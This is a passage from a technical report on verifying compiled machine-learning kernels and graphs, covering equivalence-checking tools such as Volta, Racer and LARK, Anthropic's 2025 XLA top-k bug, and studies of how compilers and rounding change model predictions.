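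A verifier could instead require bit-identical outputs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) presents a checker that predicts when two Triton kernels will produce the same bits. In a test of 51,152 configurations, every pair it certified did match. But requiring identical bits would rule out some of the best optimizations. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes fused kernels that run part of a language model up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. RESOLVE proved them equivalent to PyTorch's version, but none matches it bit for bit, because fusion changes the order of the additions.

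### Volta: comparing two kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of proof to whole kernels. Their tool, Volta, takes two kernels in PTX, plus the tensor sizes and the number of threads. It runs every thread of one thread block on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. It also looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one writes to it. Driscoll and colleagues prove that without races, the order in which the threads run can't change the result.

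Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is a harder case than multiply-and-add. A simple kernel computes the left-hand side of

$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}} = \frac{e^{x_1 - M}}{e^{x_1 - M} + e^{x_2 - M}},$$

while FlashAttention, a widely used fast kernel, computes the right-hand side, where $M$ is the larger score. Subtracting $M$ keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and the extra factor $e^{-M}$ cancels. Z3 gave up on the formulas from the FlashAttention kernels, so Driscoll and colleagues wrote their own procedure for sums of exponentials. They say that it is provably sound, unlike the one Mirage uses.

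| Kernels checked | Written by | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, seven versions | People | 121–135 seconds |
| FlashAttention, three versions | People | 158–163 seconds |
| Convolution | A language model | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, three tile sizes | TileLang, a compiler | 4–79 seconds |

The TileLang results are the most relevant here, since they check a compiler's output without trusting the compiler.

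Volta requires kernels to have fixed tensor sizes and doesn't allow the data to affect which branch a thread takes or which address it uses. This excludes the kernels that choose the top few experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Volta doesn't support square roots, so it can't check RMSNorm, a step in many language models. It also ignores conversions between number formats, so a company could round intermediate results to fewer bits than it had promised and the kernel would still pass. To catch this, a verifier would also need a numerical test, such as TAO's.

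A more serious problem for security is that Volta checks only block 0 and assumes that the others behave the same way. That assumption is reasonable for finding honest mistakes, but an attacker could write a kernel that computes correctly in block 0 and does something else in the others. The matrix multiplications in the first row of the table use 4,096 blocks. At about 128 seconds per block, checking them all would take six days of processor time, or a little over an hour on 128 cores with enough memory.

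### Racer: whole launches

*Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) checks every block but avoids most of the repeated work. Once it has proved one output correct, it reuses the proof for any other output whose formulas differ only in the names of their inputs. It also handles several launches in a row and some of the newer instructions that Volta leaves out. It accepts CUDA, Triton or PTX and returns one of three results: equivalent, inequivalent (with an input that shows the difference), or unknown.

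Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Volta detected nine of the 82. Six of the bugs caused errors smaller than the tolerance of an ordinary test. For example, one normalization kernel stores $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant, and later has to recover $v$. The correct formula is $1/r^2 - \varepsilon$, but the kernel adds $\varepsilon$ instead, so its answer is too large by $2\varepsilon$. TAO's thresholds might accept an error this small, while an exact proof rejects it. Proofs and numerical tests catch different faults, so a careful verifier would use both.

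Volta and Racer compare a kernel with another kernel, not with a graph, so somebody has to supply a simple reference kernel for every group of fused operators and check that it matches the approved graph. Vu and Tan had a language-model agent write some of their reference kernels. The proof also covers only the launch settings given to the tool, so the wrapper still needs its own approval.

### LARK: proofs against the PyTorch model

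*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares a kernel directly with PyTorch code. Language-model agents write the proof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects it, so an agent's mistake can waste time but can't get a wrong kernel accepted. A year earlier, *ProofWright* had proved full equivalence for only 14 CUDA kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output. Using Claude Opus 5.5, *LARK* proved equivalence for five fused kernels, including a FlashAttention kernel. It also rejected all 42 kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made faulty.

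Zhang and colleagues then tried LARK on ten kernels from widely used libraries such as vLLM. It proved nine and rejected the tenth for a data race that turned out to be harmless. But they had adapted the kernels first, slightly changing the meaning of nine of the ten, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit. The proofs are about the adapted kernels, so a verifier couldn't use them to approve the files the libraries ship.

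LARK's model of a GPU has unlimited memory, so its theorem doesn't rule out extra writes outside the output tensors. A kernel could compute the right output and also copy a customer's data elsewhere. Honeycomb's memory check complements LARK's proof because it would catch a write outside the application's permitted memory.

### Where the path has gaps

| Step | Tools | What a verifier still has to trust |
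|---|---|---|
| One graph to a plan for many GPUs | TrainVerify | Communication libraries |
| Graph to optimized graph | Equality saturation, with TensorRight for the rules | Any unproved rules |
| Operators to PTX | Volta and Racer, with a reference kernel; LARK | Rounding, and the tool's model of the GPU |
| PTX to machine code | None | NVIDIA's assembler and driver |
| Calls to cuBLAS and cuDNN | None | NVIDIA's libraries |
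| Wrapper or launch list | Racer, for short sequences | The rest of the wrapper |

Triton isn't in the right-hand column because, if a tool proves that the PTX matches the approved operators, it doesn't matter how Inductor wrote the Triton code or how Triton compiled it.

The path ends at PTX because SASS is largely undocumented. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, normally translates PTX into SASS machine code before the program runs. But as *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains, if a program contains no machine code for the GPU in use, the driver compiles the PTX at run time. A verifier should therefore require machine code for the exact GPU, so that the driver doesn't need to compile anything.

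The last translation, from PTX to SASS, also isn't always one-to-one. According to *SFU-Sim* (2026), a single PTX instruction for a special function such as a reciprocal can become a sequence of SASS instructions. A tool like CuLifter might eventually let someone compare the PTX with the SASS, but for now the verifier has to trust a measured copy of ptxas.

The paper on bitwise behaviour suggests a way to avoid closed libraries. Its Triton kernels reproduced cuBLAS's results exactly on more than 110,000 matrix shapes, except for 60 on which cuBLAS left out the end of the sum. A service could use such kernels in place of cuBLAS and have their PTX checked, though it would lose some speed. The 60 cuBLAS errors also show that a correctly signed vendor library can still give wrong answers.

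These tools suit Triton and XLA better than TensorRT. Triton's cache keeps the PTX beside each compiled kernel, and XLA's executables contain PTX. A TensorRT engine contains machine code, much of it from NVIDIA's closed-source kernels, so none of these tools can check it.

### Once per release, or at every start

At Volta's speed, most of these checks belong in the release process. In the earlier example of forty kernels with three candidates each, checking all 120 candidates at two minutes apiece would take four hours on one processor core. The builder could do this once and publish the 120 hashes, so each server would only have to compare hashes when it loads a kernel. LARK is even less suited to running at every start, since its proofs of the five fused kernels used an average of 107 million input tokens each.

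But a published list of hashes requires customers to trust whoever ran the checks. With a proof certificate, anyone can repeat the check, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. This approach is called proof-carrying code. *Keel* (2026) applies it to BPF programs, which users load into the Linux operating-system kernel. Keel's checker is itself formally verified, and it limits its own time and memory use before reading a certificate, so an enormous proof can't stall the machine. An earlier project, ExoBPF, shut down after its proofs turned out to be very large.

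LARK already exports a certificate that Lean can check without running LARK or trusting its agents. An attested server could therefore start with a measured copy of Lean, check the certificate for each kernel's PTX, run a measured ptxas and load the result. The verifier would approve the graph and the checking software, and wouldn't need a hash for any kernel. Nobody seems to have built this, but it would help that LARK confirms its parsed version of a kernel converts back into exactly the original bytes, which ties the proof to one file.

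The verifier would also have to approve the statement the certificate proves, because a valid proof about the wrong model is useless. In LARK, this statement depends on a Lean translation of the PyTorch code, which an agent writes and Zhang and colleagues test but don't prove correct. Somebody would have to review the translation once for each model and add its hash to the allowlist. The list would also need the GPU model and the definitions of its instructions, which Zhang and colleagues checked against real GPUs on random inputs.

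Verification would take less work if compilers produced certificates as they compiled. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, describes a system that does this. The programmer proves a simple program correct, and each optimization updates the proof along with the code, so the final GPU program comes with its own certificate. None of torch.compile, XLA and TensorRT appears to offer anything similar. As a smaller step, XLA could perhaps log every rewrite rule it applies and where. A short program could then replay the log on the approved graph, allowing only rules proved correct with TensorRight, and confirm that the result matches XLA's optimized graph.

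## Anthropic's XLA bug and a study of three compilers: when the right graph gives a different result

A server can pass an approved graph through a genuine compiler and still give different answers from the model its developers tested. This happened in August 2025, when a fault in XLA affected some answers from Anthropic's Claude language models. A 2025 study of three other compilers shows that ordinary rounding can also change a model's predictions.

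### The missing token

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September of that year. One of the three causes was a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs, which affected the step where the server picks the next token.

The model gives every possible token a probability. To avoid nonsense, the server keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.99, and draws one at random according to their probabilities. This requires sorting the probabilities, which is awkward on TPUs because a large model occupies dozens of chips and each one holds part of the list.

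In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes vanished from this list. It noticed the problem at temperature zero, where the server should always pick that token. The cause was a mismatch between number formats. Claude's code computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers, so XLA ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. The flag `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, permits this.

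Using extra precision in only some steps of a computation can make those steps disagree with the others. Suppose, for example, that one step finds in 32-bit arithmetic that the highest token probability is 0.4010. The next step keeps every token whose probability is at least that high, but reads the probabilities in bf16. Near 0.4, bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so the most likely token's probability rounds to 0.4004 and the server drops that token.

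Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when it deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem directly. The workaround no longer seemed necessary, but it had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", an operation that quickly finds the *k* most likely tokens.

*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes a common method for this operation. It splits the list into equal chunks, keeps the largest number in each chunk, and sorts only those. If the list is 9, 8, 3, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4 and each chunk has two numbers, the method returns 9, 7 and 5 as the top three, missing the 8 because it shares a chunk with the 9. It should never miss the 9, because the largest number in the list is also the largest in its chunk. Anthropic had accepted small errors among the least likely tokens in exchange for speed, but the faulty version sometimes returned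 completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

### Why the fault was hard to find

The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. According to Anthropic, it also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic doesn't fully explain this pattern, but the way XLA compiles models probably accounts for some of it. XLA makes a separate executable for each set of tensor shapes, so the executable for one batch size could be faulty while another was correct. A busy server batches each prompt with whatever others have arrived, so the same prompt could run through either executable.

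Users complained before Anthropic's own tests showed a problem. The benchmarks and safety evaluations missed it partly because Claude usually recovers from an isolated mistake. Two unrelated bugs were also active at the same time, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

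Anthropic withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the fault. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. They isolated the fault in a short program, which gave correct results on CPUs, and sent the program to Google's XLA engineers.

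Anthropic replaced it with an exact top-k operation, which was no longer nearly as slow as it had once been. It also moved some other operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

### Three definitions of equivalence

Compiled models can differ from their source even when the compiler has no bug. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared models before and after compilation with torch.compile, ONNX Runtime and TVM, an open-source compiler. They used three definitions of equivalence for models that sort inputs into classes:

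| Definition | What has to match | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | The score of every class | All possible inputs |
| Decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | All possible inputs |
| Observable decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | A finite set of tested inputs |

They compiled three image classifiers with each compiler, on a CPU and on a GPU, for a total of 18 combinations. In each combination, they ran 100 random test images through the original model and the compiled one. The scores differed in all 18, and the largest difference in each was between roughly $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$. The predicted class never changed. The compilers therefore achieved observable decision equivalence but not semantic equivalence.

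A two-operator model shows where the differences come from. TVM simplified it by working out the constants in advance:

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\Rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2$$

The two sides are equal for all real numbers, but in 64-bit floating point with $x = 1$, the left side gives 0.30000000000000004. The right side gives 0.3 if the compiler computes its new constant as 0.3 − 0.1 in the same arithmetic.

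A hundred matching predictions are weak evidence about untested inputs. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if compilation changed the prediction for 1% of inputs, 100 random tests would still miss this about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

### Searching for inputs that change the prediction

Rounding error changes a prediction only if it is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. Random photographs rarely produce a gap of less than a millionth, so Chen and colleagues searched for images that did. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and compiled them unmodified with torch.compile on a GPU. They then adjusted the pixels of ordinary photographs until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, and checked whether the compiled version predicted the same class.

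For 31 of the 100 models, Chen and colleagues found images that the original and compiled versions classified differently. When they replaced the less important pixel values with random ones, the prediction still changed in at least 80% of trials, so the effect didn't depend on one exact image. Fine-tuning didn't remove the problem in the models they tried it on.

This proves that decision equivalence fails for those 31 models, but not that it fails often. The images were artificial, and when a model's scores for two answers are nearly tied, they give little reason to prefer either one. Decision equivalence may also fail for the other 69 models, since the search could have missed such images. Language models are probably more exposed, because near-ties between tokens are common in ordinary text and one different token can change the rest of an answer. Chen and colleagues also showed that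 attackers can exploit compilation deliberately, as *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) had shown earlier.

### Which checks would have noticed

Nobody tampered with Anthropic's service or with the 31 popular models. The table applies the checks a verifier might use to each fault, assuming Anthropic's TPU servers could produce attestation reports like a GPU server's.

| Check | Precision mismatch | Top-k fault | Prediction changed by rounding |
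|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash, signed compilation or graph hash | No | No | No |
| Proof of equivalence over real numbers | No | Yes, if the tool can handle sorting | No |
| Rerun with a numerical tolerance | Yes, for an affected request | Yes, for an affected request | No |
| Test of the compiled model | Only with an affected input | Only with an affected batch size and configuration | Only with a nearly tied input |

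The checks in the first row establish where code came from or which model it belongs to. Anthropic deployed the rewrite itself, so it would have put the new hashes on its allowlist. A signed manifest sent to the verifier would also have been accurate, because genuine XLA compiled the approved graph, even though it compiled it incorrectly.

Recording number formats in the graph hash wouldn't have revealed the precision mismatch either. The graph would have specified bf16, and XLA would still have computed some steps in 32 bits because the flag allowed it. The verifier would also have to require this flag to be off.

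A proof in real-number arithmetic would miss the precision mismatch, because without rounding every step would give the same most likely token. It could expose the top-k fault, because losing the largest value is wrong in any arithmetic. But Volta's restrictions on data-dependent code would rule out most sorting kernels.

An auditor who reran an affected request would probably have noticed the missing token, since its absence is a far larger change than rounding normally causes. The fault's inconsistency might have helped, because a rerun with a different batch size could have given the right result. The auditor would need the server's random numbers to repeat its choice of token, and a special rule for an operation that is allowed to miss some values. A prediction changed by rounding is harder to catch, because a score difference of a millionth can fall within thresholds like TAO's.

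Attestation could still have helped Anthropic's customers. In its post, Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers could not check this. Matching hashes for the graph and the weights would have been evidence that the servers had loaded the promised model, making a bug a more likely explanation for the poor responses than a cheaper model. A log of executable hashes would also have shown which servers loaded the faulty code, and when. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic could say only that it believed some requests might have been affected.

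### Bugs in genuine compilers

Bugs like Anthropic's also occur in torch.compile. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs in which torch.compile produced wrong outputs without any error message, drawn from two years of reports on PyTorch's public issue tracker, up to April 2025. A bug of this kind stopped the language model OLMo from training properly.

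About 20% of the bugs affected the graph itself. In most of these, torch.compile misread the model's Python code, and in the others it reused a stored graph that no longer applied. If the verifier gets its approved hash by capturing the graph with the same faulty version of PyTorch, the hashes match and the mistake goes unnoticed.

Another 72% or so arose in the handling of operators or memory, where a correct graph can be compiled into incorrect code. The most common type involved operators that overwrite an existing tensor instead of creating a new one. If two names refer to the same memory and the compiler fails to account for this, a later step may read the wrong values.

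Li, Li and colleagues tried five leading compiler-testing tools, which together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark and none of those that affected the graph. Their own tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to modify existing tests. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers have confirmed or fixed.

NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, also has bugs, and a verifier has to trust it even with a proof about a kernel's PTX. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, May 2026) describes testing ptxas with randomly generated programs, using software that AI models wrote and ran largely unattended. In three days the models found 40 programs that ptxas translated incorrectly, and a week later the total was about 80.

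Some of those programs probably exposed the same bug. Lebar tested generated programs rather than deployed models, so his results don't show how often real kernels are affected. But fairly ordinary sequences of instructions triggered many of the failures.

### Testing the exact binary

The best response to these problems is to test the compiled model and approve only the file that passed. The builder compiles once, as with a TensorRT engine, but tests the file on the type of GPU the service uses before publishing its hash. Attestation then shows that the server loaded the tested file. The tests can reveal faults from any stage of compilation, including ptxas, even if nobody knows the cause.

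*ProCerDCL* gives a way to state what such tests establish. The tester chooses a source of random inputs and a limit on how often predictions may change, such as once per 1,000 inputs. ProCerDCL runs the original and compiled models on each input in turn and counts the disagreements. It accepts the compiled model once the evidence shows that the true disagreement rate is within the limit, and rejects it once the evidence shows that the rate exceeds the limit by a chosen margin. ProCerDCL gives no verdict if the evidence supports neither conclusion after a maximum number of inputs.

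Li, Zhang and colleagues used ProCerDCL to run 840 checks on models compiled with TensorRT and Inductor, with a limit of one in 1,000. It accepted 817, rejected 4 and gave no verdict on 19. Each check covered only small random changes to one starting input, so an acceptance doesn't apply to the model's behaviour in general. Random changes are also unlikely to hit the near-ties that Chen and colleagues had to search for.

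The method assumes that the answer to one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs or on the others in its batch. Anthropic's fault broke that assumption, since it appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size. A careful builder would therefore test every executable separately, with debugging tools off. Suppose a service has executables for six prompt lengths and eight batch sizes, or 48 in all. To be 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 gives a wrong result, the builder needs 2,995 random tests per executable without a failure, because $0.999^{2995}$ is just under 0.05. For all 48, that is 143,760 tests, which is manageable for a company that does it once per release.

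The test results don't carry over if each machine compiles its own copy, because a machine's autotuner may pick a different combination of kernels than the builder tested. Testing each candidate kernel separately would take less work than testing every combination, but it could miss a fault that, like Anthropic's, depends on neighbouring operations. Reusing saved autotuning choices would make the server's copy much closer to the tested one, but the verifier can't confirm that they are the same program unless their bytes are identical.

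Each server could instead test its own copy before accepting requests. Measured software would run the copy on stored inputs, compare the results with the builder's published reference answers, and record the outcome in a run-time register. The server wouldn't have to run the original model, but every start would take longer. If an unusual request later made the server compile new code, it would have to repeat the tests on that code while the customer waited.
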